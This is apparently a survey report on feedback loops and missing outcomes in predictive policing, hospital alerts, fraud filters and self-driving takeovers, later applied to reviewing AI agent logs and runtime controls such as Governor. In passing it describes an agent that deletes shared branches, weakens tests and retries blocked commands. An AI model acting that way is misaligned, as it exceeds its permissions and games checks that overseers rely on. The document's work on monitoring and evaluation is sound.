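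If the crime rates differ at all, the urn model eventually sends nearly every patrol to the district with more crime. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in district A and 11% of the time in district B. In proportion to crime, B should get 52% of the patrols, but its share approaches 100%.

This result describes the limit, which can take a very long time to approach. By a rough calculation that ignores chance, an urn with ten balls of each colour would need about three trillion patrols before B's share reached 90%. If the rates were 10% and 20%, it would need about 4,800, and a force that makes 100 patrols a day would make that many in seven weeks. The urn can quickly exaggerate a large difference in crime, but when two districts are nearly alike, the starting record matters far more than the runaway effect.

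### Reports, and a correction to the data

So far the urn contains only discovered incidents, meaning crimes that an officer finds on patrol. Police records also contain reported incidents, which come from residents and don't depend on where the officer is. If reports add balls to the urn too, both districts gain balls every day and neither can disappear from the record. But the patrolled district still gains extra balls from discoveries, so the loop continues in a weaker form.

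The formula that Ensign and colleagues derived shows how much weaker. If the crime rates are 10% in A and 20% in B, B's share of patrols settles at these values:

| Weight of reports in the record | Weight of discoveries | B's share of patrols |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 90% | 91% |
| 50% | 50% | 73% |
| 100% | 0% | 67% |

Only the last figure matches B's share of the crime. But if the two districts had equal crime rates, giving reports any weight would eventually bring the split to 50:50. These results assume that residents of both districts report the same fraction of crimes.

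Ensign and colleagues also found a way to correct the discovered incidents before they reach the prediction software. Each time an officer finds a crime, the department discards the record with a probability equal to the chance that the patrol had of going to that district. If x is A's share of patrols and the crime rates are λ(A) and λ(B), the chance per day of adding a record is

- for A: x × λ(A) × (1 − x)
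- for B: (1 − x) × λ(B) × x.

Both expressions contain x × (1 − x), so their ratio is λ(A) to λ(B). Suppose A gets 90% of patrols and both districts have a crime rate of 10%. In 1,000 days the officer will find about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The department keeps a tenth of the crimes found in A and nine-tenths of those found in B, which leaves about nine from each district.

This discards 82 of the 100 records. A department could instead keep them all and divide each district's finds by its chance of a patrol, a method that survey statisticians have used since the 1950s. That gives 90 / 0.9 = 100 for A and 10 / 0.1 = 100 for B. Reports need no correction, because they don't depend on where the patrol went.

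Ensign and colleagues tested the correction with drug-crime figures from Oakland, California. They compared the two areas with the most recorded incidents, where the busier area should have received 56.7% of the patrols. Using discovered incidents alone, the uncorrected urn came to send every patrol there over 1,000 simulated days. Giving reported and discovered incidents equal weight reduced the error, and by the formula the share would settle at about 60%. The corrected urn approached the right share. They then applied the same correction to the inputs of PredPol's algorithm and ran it for a simulated year, 300 times. The predictions had varied wildly from run to run without the correction, but now fluctuated around the right value, although they were still noisy.

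The correction requires that every district have some chance of a patrol (positivity) and that the department know that chance. The simulation met both conditions by choosing districts with a weighted coin toss. In normal use PredPol sends officers to the boxes with the highest predictions, so a box just below the cut-off has no chance of a patrol, and no weight can make up for the crime officers would have found there. A department can avoid this by adding some randomness. Kapustin, Neumann and Ludwig (2022), in *Policing and Management*, describe a tool in Chicago that randomises which high-crime areas it shows to officers, although they used the randomisation to measure how well police districts followed the tool, not to correct its data.

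### Drug crime in Oakland

The Oakland figures came from an earlier simulation in *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016). Nobody can directly observe the real pattern of crime to compare it with police records, so Lum and Isaac studied drug crime, which they could estimate from a national health survey that asks people about their drug use. They combined the survey with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matches the city's demographics, to estimate the number of drug users in each square of a grid over Oakland. Estimated rates of drug use were fairly even across the city, but the areas around West Oakland and International Boulevard, whose residents are mostly poor and not white, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

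Lum and Isaac then used PredPol's published algorithm to choose targets for each day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. It reproduced a pattern already present in records that police had made without it, so this result doesn't involve a feedback loop.

To add a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would observe 20% more crime in a square whenever the algorithm targeted it, and they fed the extra crimes into the next day's prediction. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and untargeted squares grew wider than it had with the original records alone.

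The 20% is an assumption, so the simulation is evidence about the direction of the loop but not its size. The assumption is also milder than the urn model's. A square that the algorithm targeted every day would gain a fifth more records, and untargeted squares would keep all of theirs, whereas a district without patrols adds nothing to an urn of discovered incidents. No police force acted on these predictions. The Markup (2021), a technology news site, points out that the study used no predictions from PredPol's actual deployments.

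Some critics objected that people don't always use drugs at home, so a map of where drug users live is a poor guide to where drug crimes happen. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession rather than dealing. The feedback loop doesn't depend on the map, because even if the records had been representative at the start, the extra crimes found in targeted squares would have made them unrepresentative.

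### Arrests in Los Angeles

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed arrests from a randomised trial of real patrols in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day the algorithm and a human crime analyst separately chose 20 boxes for extra patrols. Officers received one of the two maps at random and didn't know that an algorithm had drawn some of them. The comparison covered 249 days with the algorithm's map and 261 with the analyst's.

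The ethnic mix of the people arrested did not differ detectably between the two kinds of day (p = 0.70). Total arrests in each division were also about the same, or slightly lower with the algorithm. Inside the boxes, however, officers made about twice as many arrests on the algorithm's days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to better predictions, because the algorithm's boxes also had more crime:

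| Division | Arrests per crime, analyst's boxes | Arrests per crime, algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Southwest | 10.3% | 10.7% |

Only the drop in Foothill was statistically significant. The measure can hide an effect of the patrols, because a patrol that discovers a crime and makes an arrest adds to both the arrest count and the crime count.

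The trial is good evidence that the algorithm didn't make arrests more biased than the analysts' maps did, though The Markup notes that PredPol's founders carried out the research. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that the trial can't show whether arrests were biased under both maps.

The trial also could not have detected a feedback loop. The two maps alternated at random within each division, so crimes that officers recorded on the algorithm's days were in the history available to both the algorithm and the analyst the next morning. Any feedback would therefore have affected both kinds of day. To detect it, a department would have to use the algorithm in some areas and not in others for many months, keep their data separate and compare how concentrated the patrols became. The Los Angeles algorithm also lacked the link between patrols and recorded crime that drives the urn model, because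 its inputs were burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims mostly report.

### Does reported crime solve the problem?

PredPol has made a similar point in its defence, saying that it uses neither arrests nor drug offences. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested how well a system would work if it learned only from victims' reports. They simulated six years of crime in Bogotá, where the chamber of commerce asks about 10,000 residents whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police. The share of victims who told the police ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's districts.

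A model similar to PredPol's used the simulated reports to choose 50 one-kilometre squares a day as hot spots. In Usaquén, where 13% of victims report, it chose on average 20% as many squares as it should have. In Kennedy, where 28% report, it chose 26% more than it should have. Patrols did not affect reports in this simulation, so no feedback loop made the error grow. A department that switches from discovered to reported incidents may therefore stop the error from growing without removing it.

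Even knowing the reporting rates didn't fully solve the problem. When Akpinar and colleagues divided each prediction by its district's reporting rate, many districts got roughly the right number of hot spots, but not always in the right places, because a rate for a whole district doesn't show which squares had the unreported crimes.

### Later evidence

Reports may also depend on patrols, as Jabri (2023) found in *Algorithmic Policing*, which studied a US jurisdiction of over a million people. In November 2019, the police there added two types of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used to draw its boxes. Officers received the new boxes, but the software kept computing the old ones in the background. Engineers call it shadow mode when a system records its decisions but nobody acts on them. Running the old version this way gave Jabri a control group of high-risk boxes that officers were not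 told to patrol.

Sending a box to officers reduced serious property and violent crime there by about 30%. It also increased calls about gunshots by about 0.5 per 1,000 boxes per shift, which is close to the average for such boxes. Residents may be more willing to call when police are nearby, and officers may hear shots themselves. Recorded traffic incidents also seem to have risen, though the evidence is weak.

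In the one-number case from the theory of retraining, e would be negative for burglary and positive for gunshot calls. PredPol's inputs in this jurisdiction included both, so a single system could contain loops that ran in opposite directions. But Jabri had no data on where officers went, and measured one step of the loop, not its effect over many rounds.

Jabri also found that the patrols widened racial gaps in arrests for traffic incidents and serious violent crime. This is compatible with the Los Angeles result because Jabri compared boxes that officers were told to patrol with similar boxes they weren't told to patrol, while the Los Angeles trial compared two ways of choosing the boxes.

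Predictions about people can have a similar effect. In 2013 Chicago police tested a list of the people they considered most at risk of involvement in gun violence, and referred those people to local commanders for preventive action. *Predictions put into practice*, an evaluation of the pilot, found that people on the list were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. One possible reason is that officers used the list to look for suspects.

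Better field measurements are hard to get because crime in a small area is rare. The National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) describes an experiment in Philadelphia in which marked patrol cars reduced property crime by 31%, which amounted to three crimes in three months. Researchers also now have fewer chances to follow a system for years. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020 and Oakland banned predictive policing in January 2021, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*.

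Evidence on longer-term effects still comes from simulation. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) replayed 300 days of Baltimore's crime records under PredPol and under hot-spot mapping, an older method that maps where past crimes cluster. Its eight settings varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether the data included residents' reports. Patrols became less evenly distributed across neighbourhoods in all eight settings under PredPol, in six with hot-spot maps based on the previous month's crimes, and in three with maps based on a longer history.

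The loop therefore doesn't require sophisticated software. PredPol was more accurate than the hot-spot maps in most settings and distributed patrols more evenly on average, though the inequality in its patrols tended to grow faster. Patrols shifted towards black neighbourhoods when PredPol used records of aggravated assault, but mostly towards white ones when it used records of all crimes. Semsar and colleagues assumed that patrols don't deter crime, so their simulation leaves out the effect that Jabri measured most clearly.

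### From patrols to log reviews

None of these studies involved AI agents, so any lesson for agents is an inference. Kinds of failure in an agent's log correspond to districts, and reviewers' time corresponds to patrols. A run that a monitor flags is like a discovered incident because it came to light only where someone had decided to look, whereas a user's complaint, like a reported incident, can arrive even if no one was looking.

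The agent described earlier deletes shared branches and weakens tests equally often, but its log contains 180 known deletions and only 4 known cases of weakened tests. Suppose the team divides its reviewing time in proportion to known cases, and an hour spent looking for either failure is equally likely to find one. The split then behaves like an urn that starts with 180 balls of one colour and 4 of the other, and in the long run the team would spend about 98% of its reviewing time on deletions. User complaints would bring the split closer to 50/50 if users noticed both failures equally often, but a missing branch is much easier to notice than a weakened test, so the complaints would also be biased, as the reports were in Bogotá.

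The analogy is weaker where a control checks every action. An officer can't patrol two districts at the same time, but software that checks a command for branch deletion can also check it for weakened tests with little extra computation. Attention is then scarce only at review, when people decide which runs to read and which failures deserve a new rule. The analogy still holds for failures that the control can't recognise, because checking every action doesn't help to find them.

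A team that reviews logs also has an advantage over the police, because an unread run stays in the log, while a crime that nobody notices may leave no record. Reviewers can therefore read a random sample of runs and weight what they find by the review rate, which is a version of the correction that Ensign and colleagues proposed. The correction fails if they read only flagged runs.

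## Hospital alerts, payment filters and safety drivers

Reading a random sample of runs can reveal failures that nobody flagged, but it can't show what a blocked action would have done. Hospitals, payment companies and developers of self-driving cars have the same gap in their records. When a doctor treats a patient because of an alert, a filter declines a payment, or a safety driver takes the wheel, the records don't show what would have happened otherwise. None of the studies below involved AI agents, but these fields have had longer to work out how to recover missing outcomes.

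### Alerts that prevent what they predict

A prognostic model estimates a patient's chance of an outcome such as death or kidney failure. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, argued that the better such a model works, and the better the treatment it prompts, the faster the model will appear to get worse. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, illustrate this with an alert that warns of a dangerous fall in blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, which prevent the fall. The record then shows a high-risk patient whose blood pressure stayed safe, so a later evaluation counts the alert as a false alarm.

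Retraining on such records makes matters worse, because the new model learns that patients like this one are safe. Vaid and colleagues (2023) estimated the damage by simulating the use of predictive models, and its effect on patients, with data from 130,000 real intensive-care admissions. The admissions were to hospitals in New York and Boston, according to Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* The models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days after admission.

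HealthDay (2023) gives the results for three situations:

- A hospital acts on a model that predicts death, then retrains it once. The retrained model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity.
- A hospital acts on a model that predicts kidney injury, then builds a new model that predicts death. The new model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity.
- A hospital uses both models at once. Each reduces the effective accuracy of the other by 1% to 28%.

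Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome for whom the model raises no alert. In the retraining test, Vaid and colleagues held sensitivity, the share of deaths the model predicts, at 90%. A fall in specificity from 80% to 60% would raise false alerts from 200 to 400 per 1,000 survivors.

In the second situation, nobody had ever acted on a prediction of death. Treatment prompted by the kidney model had prevented some deaths as well as kidney injuries, and that was enough to distort the data for a different model. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that Vaid and colleagues advise developers to simulate their updating strategy separately for every hospital that will use the model. They also recommend recording how and when predictions influence treatment, which most of the proposed corrections require.

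### When accuracy rises as patients do worse

A model's accuracy can fall when its use helps patients and rise when its use harms them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and it reserves radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumours because they have the best prospects. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The patients who benefited from treatment no longer receive it, and they now die sooner, as the model predicted.

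A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In one hypothetical example, half the cancer patients have slow-growing tumours and a 60% chance of survival with or without radiotherapy. The other half have a 40% chance with radiotherapy and a 20% chance without. In a second example, a ward uses an alert for septic shock. Half its patients have a 10% risk, and the other half have a 40% risk that early treatment cuts to 10%.

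| | Radiotherapy model | Septic shock alert |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or shocks before the model | 50% | 25% |
| Deaths or shocks after | 60% | 10% |
| AUC before | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| AUC after | 0.71 | 0.50 |

A hospital that compared the two models by AUC would choose the one that kills patients over the one that saves them. These figures are invented, but van Amsterdam and colleagues found in simulations with ordinary treatment effects that a harmful model could gain more than 0.1 in AUC. To interpret a change in AUC, a hospital also needs to know whether the predicted outcome is good or bad and whom it treated before it started using the model. Their proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that had previously treated everybody or nobody.

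They also proved that a model is useless for choosing treatments if its predicted risks match the observed ones both before and after deployment, because the risks would no longer match if acting on the model had changed anyone's outcome.

A fixed cut-off can make a harmful prediction permanent. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance. The transplant patients go without it and die, and the retrained model predicts a 0% chance for this group. If ECMO later improved enough to save such patients, the hospital's records would not show it.

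### Heart disease in patients nobody tested

Doctors' choices about whom to test can also bias what a model learns. Doctors confirm a blocked coronary artery by passing a thin tube into the heart's blood vessels, a procedure called catheterisation. Records of confirmed disease therefore cover only the patients whom doctors chose for the procedure.

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from emergency patients who had undergone catheterisation. The models predicted well which of these patients would receive a stent or bypass within ten days, with AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770. For untested patients, Schubert and colleagues compared the models' scores with major cardiac events over the next 30 days. The AUCs were 0.381 to 0.478, meaning that patients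 the models ranked as safer tended to have more cardiac events.

Scores below 0.5 are odd, because a model that had learned nothing would score 0.5. They arise because doctors see things the ECG doesn't show, such as chest pain and blood tests. For example, if 1,000 patients have normal ECGs and 100 of them have a heart condition that an ECG can't detect, doctors might catheterise 90 of those 100 because of their symptoms, and also 90 of the other 900. Half of the tested patients would then have the condition, compared with 10 of the 820 untested ones, or 1.2%. If doctors test patients with abnormal ECGs whatever their symptoms, only about 10% of those patients would have this condition. A model trained only on the ECGs of tested patients would therefore learn that a normal ECG is a danger sign.

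The results for different diagnoses fit this account. Schubert and colleagues trained further models on catheterised patients in Chongqing and applied them to the untested American patients. Models for types of heart attack that show up on an ECG had AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709. A model for unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, had an AUC of 0.310. Cardiac events followed in 5.7% of the untested patients in the top tenth of angina scores and in 34.3% of those in the bottom tenth.

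Cardiac events within 30 days are an imperfect proxy for missed heart disease, so the change of outcome may explain part of the drop in performance between tested and untested patients. It can't explain why the angina model did so much worse than the heart-attack models, since all of them were evaluated on the same outcome in the same patients.

Schubert and colleagues also tried to correct the problem in a simulation by giving more weight to tested patients who resembled untested ones. This prevented the reversal when the weights were based on the true chance of testing, including the information that only the doctors had, but not when they were based on the ECG alone. A hospital could calculate the weights that worked only if its records contained the doctors' reasons for testing.

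### Estimating the risk without treatment

Lenert and colleagues suggested that prognostic models should include the treatments patients receive. In *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims*, Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues replied that this isn't enough. An alert should be based on the patient's risk if nobody intervenes. Adding treatment to an ordinary regression won't reliably estimate that risk, because doctors choose and adjust treatments according to the patient's condition. Treated patients may therefore do worse than untreated ones even when the treatment helps.

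Statisticians have methods for this, but they need detailed treatment records and must assume that those records include everything that influenced the doctors. The ECG study gives reason to doubt that assumption, and randomisation removes the need for it. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest trials in which randomly chosen wards or hospitals use a model and others don't. They acknowledge that such trials are expensive, can take years and are sometimes unethical, and that the model may be out of date by the time the results arrive.

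### Payments released on purpose

A payment processor learns that an online payment was fraudulent when the cardholder notices and disputes it, which can take weeks or months. If the processor blocked the payment, there is nothing to dispute, so the record can't show whether the buyer was a thief or an honest customer. Blocked payments can outnumber those with known outcomes. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, trained a fraud filter for eBay on about 2.06 million approved payments with known outcomes and 3.91 million that an older system had blocked.

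Michael Manapat's 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes first-hand how the payment company Stripe dealt with the problem. In Manapat's example, a team trains a fraud model, uses it to block payments for a year, then trains a new model the same way on that year's data. The new model is much worse. Manapat attributes most of the decline to the first model, because the payments it blocked are missing from the new data. People often assume instead that fraudsters have changed their tactics.

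Stripe's first remedy was to let through a random 5% of the payments it would have blocked. When the team evaluates the old model or trains a new one, it gives each of these payments a weight of 20, which is 1 divided by the 5% chance of release, as in the correction for police patrols. Payments that the filter would have approved get a weight of 1.

Manapat works through an example with invented figures. The filter scores a million payments from 0 to 100 and blocks all but 5,000 of the 100,000 that score above 50. The team finds that 4,000 of those 5,000 are fraudulent, so it estimates that 80,000 of the 100,000 are. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments score below 50 and go through. The filter therefore catches 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. Without the weights, the team would count 4,000 high-scoring frauds and 10,000 low-scoring ones, and would conclude that the filter catches only 29%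 of fraud.

In the example, releasing payments that the filter would have blocked adds 4,000 frauds to the 10,000 it already misses, an increase of 40%. Manapat suggests setting a budget for these deliberate losses, for instance $10,000 a month, and spending most of it where the filter's predictions are least certain. Stripe therefore moved to a release rate that depends on the score. A payment just above the threshold has a fairly high chance of release, while one that scores 100 might have a 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 chance.

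Manapat's small example of such data has four payments that went through:

| Score | Chance of going through | Weight | Fraud? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1 | No |
| 45 | 100% | 1 | Yes |
| Between 50 and 62 | 25% | 4 | No |
| 65 | 20% | 5 | Yes |

If the filter blocks everything above 50, it blocks a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraud, so 56% of its blocks are correct. It catches 5 of the 6 units of fraud. Raising the threshold to 62 would make every block correct and catch the same amount of fraud. Lowering it to 40 would catch all the fraud, with 60% of blocks correct. Four payments are far too few for a real decision, but with millions, a team can compare any number of thresholds or new models on the same data without deploying any of them.

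The method had two problems in practice. A payment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of release has a weight of 10,000, so one such payment could make Stripe's estimates jump when it entered or left the 90-day window. The method also assumes that payments are independent, but a fraudster whose card is declined will try again. If each attempt has a 5% chance of release, a fraudster who tries ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one payment through. Manapat's solution is to randomise once per checkout session, so that either every attempt in it goes through or none does. An agent that retries a blocked command would cause the same problem as the fraudster.

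Releases are worthwhile because many blocks are wrong. Stripe's *How we built it*, from about 2023, puts fraud at roughly 1 payment in 1,000 and the filter's wrongful blocks at 0.1% of legitimate payments. A million payments would then include about 1,000 frauds and 1,000 wrongful blocks. Even if the filter caught every fraud, only about half of the payments it blocked would be fraudulent. Likewise, at the error rates Anthropic measured for its auto mode, most blocks are mistakes if fewer than about 1 in 200 tool calls are dangerous.

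*Discriminative Data-driven Self-adaptive Fraud Control Decision System with Incomplete Information* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes a broader test at Microsoft, which sampled up to 3% of the payments in one part of its online business and approved every sampled payment it would otherwise have rejected. The test ran for 14 weeks, and outcomes took up to 12 weeks to become final. The results showed that human reviewers had been rejecting too many honest customers. Three new decision systems trained on these data sent 64% to 93% fewer payments to reviewers than the existing system and would have earned about $80,000 to $98,000 more on the sample. Those gains only compare the systems' decisions, so they don't subtract the fraud that Microsoft let through to obtain the data.

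A company can limit that loss by choosing which blocked payments to release. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) suggests favouring payments where the expected cost is low or the model is unsure. Insurers have the reverse problem, since they learn whether a claim is fraudulent only if they investigate it. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that investigating only the most suspicious claims can teach an insurer the wrong signs of fraud. It recommends choosing claims at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its predicted risk.

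The eBay filter is trained without releasing any blocked payments. Where an outcome is missing, training uses the risk score from eBay's newest models instead. When the filter was set to catch 80% of fraud by value, 55.2% of the money it blocked was fraudulent, compared with 50.4% for a filter trained only on approved payments. But the test needed known outcomes, and payments that were actually blocked have none, so it can't show whether the scores were right for those payments. Qu and colleagues warn that the scores may carry over the old system's bias and shouldn't be treated as true outcomes.

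### Crashes that a safety driver prevented

Companies that test self-driving cars put a trained operator behind the wheel to take over if needed. If the operator brakes in time, the record contains a takeover instead of a crash. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Schwall, Daniel and colleagues estimated what the operators had prevented. All five worked for Waymo, which developed the cars' self-driving system. The data covered 6.1 million miles with an operator around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019, and 65,000 miles without one between January 2019 and September 2020.

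For each takeover, Waymo simulated what the car would have done if the operator hadn't intervened. It ran the software from the car's exact position and speed, with the recorded sensor data, and checked whether the simulated path crossed anyone else's recorded path. If the paths crossed, the other road user might still have reacted in time to avoid a collision. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the operator takes over and speeds up again. The driver behind has no reason to brake, so a simulation that replays that driver's recorded path shows them running into the slowing car. Waymo therefore replaced the recorded path with the output of a model of how people brake and swerve, fitted to data on real collisions and near-collisions.

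With operators aboard, the cars had 18 actual contacts with other road users, and the simulation added 29. The count includes every touch, even a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. Schwall and colleagues expected none of the 47 contacts to cause severe or life-threatening injuries.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning | 1 | 14 |
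| Sideswipe, same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Struck by pedestrian or cyclist | 1 | 2 |
| Head-on or opposite-direction sideswipe | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **18** | **29** |

The actual contacts alone give a misleading picture of the car's risks and would have led an engineer to work on the wrong problem first. In 14 of the 18, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, which an operator can do little to prevent. Only one was a crossing or turning collision, compared with 15 of the 47 actual and simulated contacts, because operators had prevented the other 14. Of the eight most serious contacts, in which an airbag would deploy, five occurred only in the simulation.

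Counting takeovers instead would mislead in the other direction, because the simulation found no contact in more than 99.9% of them. If that share applies to these miles, the 29 simulated contacts came from more than 29,000 takeovers, most of which had nothing to do with safety.

The simulation covers only a few seconds after each takeover, because human behaviour is much harder to predict over longer periods. For simplicity, the model gives each road user a single fixed reaction, but real drivers vary, and a slightly slower reaction might turn a near miss into a crash. Schwall and colleagues call the results informative but not definitive. Waymo also had an interest in a low count, and outsiders could not rerun its proprietary models.

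Waymo uses these simulations to improve its software and adds each takeover to a library of test scenarios for later versions. For the published count, however, Schwall and colleagues used the software that had been driving at the time. Newer software had already been improved using those takeovers, so testing it on them would have made it look better than it was. A new rule also looks better than it is when a team tests it on the incidents that inspired it.

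### Which outcomes can be recovered

Payments are the easiest of the three to release. A released payment costs the company little more than the payment's value and some fees, and within about three months it is fairly clear whether the payment was fraudulent. Simulating the outcome would be much harder, because it would require already knowing whether the payer is a thief, which is what the filter is meant to predict.

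A company can't let cars crash to find out whether its operators were right to take over. But it can credibly simulate the first seconds after a takeover, because they depend on physics, software the company can rerun and a few human reactions.

Hospitals often can't leave a patient untreated to test an alert, and nobody can reliably simulate how that patient would have fared over five days. Estimating what happens to models on average, as Vaid and colleagues did, is much easier. Hospitals can still follow up the patients they didn't test, and randomise which wards get an alert while it is unclear whether the alert helps.

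An agent's actions seem to include all three kinds, though applying this to agents is an inference. If a control blocks searches of public web pages, the team could let a random few through with almost no harm. If it blocks a command to delete a branch, the team could run the command on a copy of the repository and see exactly which files disappear, though not how colleagues would have reacted. If it blocks an email to a customer, the team could not take the email back after releasing it, or reliably simulate the customer's reply. The team would therefore recover outcomes mostly from low-risk or self-contained actions, and rules learned from those outcomes may not hold for the blocks that matter most.

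## Before-and-after evidence from an agent whose rules came from its own logs

Governor is a runtime control used on a working agent. Its developer, Deng, found rules in the agent's log, put them into effect, and then revised them using the log the agent produced while they were in effect. Deng's *Your Agent Has a Genome* reports enough figures to check much of the reasoning.

Governor runs inside DunCrew, an open-source assistant that searches the web, edits files and runs commands on its user's own computer. Deng analysed 347 runs from eight days in spring 2026, apparently all from one user. Governor was off for the first 101 runs and on for the other 246. It nudges the assistant but never blocks it, so no outcomes are missing from the log. Any distortion comes from the nudges and from the way Deng compares the runs.

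### From four letters to seven rules

Deng reduces each run to a string of letters, one per step:

- X (explore): reading files or searching
- E (execute): writing, renaming or deleting something
- P (plan): working out what to do
- V (verify): checking a result, for example with a test

An agent that reads two files, makes a plan, edits a file and tests the edit produces the string XXPEV, one letter per step. The string leaves out what the agent read or wrote, so it can show that an agent explored 12 times in a row, but not whether it was looking in the right place.

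The rules came from 92 runs recorded before deployment. For each run, Deng calculated eight features, such as the share of planning steps and the longest unbroken stretch of exploration. A feature became a candidate for a rule if its correlation with success was above 0.1 or below -0.1. Deng tried different thresholds for each candidate and kept the one that best separated successful runs from failed ones. At the failure rate of that period, 92 runs would contain about 11 failures, so two or three unusual runs could have moved a threshold.

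| The rule fires when | Advice to the agent | Runs in which it fired | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent explores 12 times in a row | Stop and change direction | 146 | 98.6% |
| It switches between kinds of step more than 60% of the time | Focus on one direction | 88 | 95.5% |
| It executes 3 times in a row without verifying | Verify the work now | 54 | 96.3% |
| Exploration exceeds 55% of exploring and executing steps | Explore less, execute more | 50 | 96.0% |
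| It plans in the second half of a run | Stop re-planning | 32 | 93.8% |
| Its last 5 steps are all the same | Break the loop | 14 | 100% |
| The run reaches 12 steps | End the run (later disabled) | 43 | 100% |

The nudges are short. The exploration nudge gives the number of exploratory steps so far and asks the agent to re-analyse the problem and try a completely different approach.

Every 50 runs, a threshold tuner compares the success rates of runs with and without each rule's nudge, provided each group has at least 20 runs. It uses a chi-square test to check whether the rates differ by more than chance would easily explain. If the nudged runs did better, the tuner makes the rule stricter, and if they did worse, it relaxes the rule.

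### The results

The success rates, steps and tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) in the table below are Deng's. The failure counts are this report's own calculation from the percentages, and they add up to 26, the total Deng gives for all 347 runs.

| | Runs | Success | Failures | Average steps | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | 101 | 88.1% | 12 | 22.2 | 275,000 |
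| After deployment | 246 | 94.3% | 14 | 14.0 | 154,000 |
| After, at least one rule fired | 193 | 96.4% | 7 | 16.3 | 179,000 |
| After, no rule fired | 53 | 86.8% | 7 | 5.6 | 65,000 |

The success rate rose by 6.2 percentage points and token use fell by 44%. Deng attributes most of the benefit to the exploration rule, arguing that it interrupts long, wasteful searches.

Deng also describes a controlled comparison between Governor and the agent's built-in error recovery. Governor's results in that comparison, 94.3% success and 154,000 tokens, are exactly those of the 246 runs after deployment. It therefore seems to be the same before-and-after comparison with the earlier runs grouped differently, not a separate experiment.

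### Re-analysis: 12 failures against 14

The rise in success could be due to chance. If nothing had really changed, a difference at least this large would occur about 5% of the time by an ordinary chi-square test (p = 0.047), or about 8% with Yates's correction, which makes the test more cautious for small counts (p = 0.078). Governor's tuner uses the corrected test with a 5% cut-off, so it would not have classified Governor's own deployment as an improvement. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about 1 point worse to 13 points better.

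The improvement is also surprisingly large for a set of nudges. At the earlier failure rate, the 246 later runs would have produced about 29 failures instead of 14. No rule fired in 7 of those 14, so if similar failures were equally common before deployment, Governor could have prevented only about 22 of the 29. The nudges would have had to prevent 15 of those 22, or two-thirds, without turning any successes into failures. In the household experiment by Vasudev and colleagues, warnings rescued a net 3% or so of failures at best, which is a far smaller effect. That agent was much weaker than Deng's, however, so the two results are only loosely comparable.

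Nudges also have little room for error when an agent usually succeeds. Deng's agent failed in 12% of runs before deployment. Under the break-even condition in *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), nudging such an agent helps on balance only if the share of failures it prevents is more than 7.4 times the share of successes it turns into failures.

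Deng says this was not a randomised trial and lists changes in the tasks, the user's behaviour and unrelated parts of the system as possible explanations. Deng also says a randomised test with a concurrent control group would give stronger evidence. Other records make some of these explanations more concrete.

The language model may have changed partway through the 347 runs. Deng names one model for all of them, but OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, dates that model's release to March 30 (*Qwen3.6 Plus Preview*, 2026). The period before deployment ran from March 27 to March 30, so most of the first 101 runs must have used a different model unless Deng had earlier access through another provider. A change of model would matter a great deal. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks and found that agents with the same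 language model agreed on far more tasks than agents with the same surrounding software.

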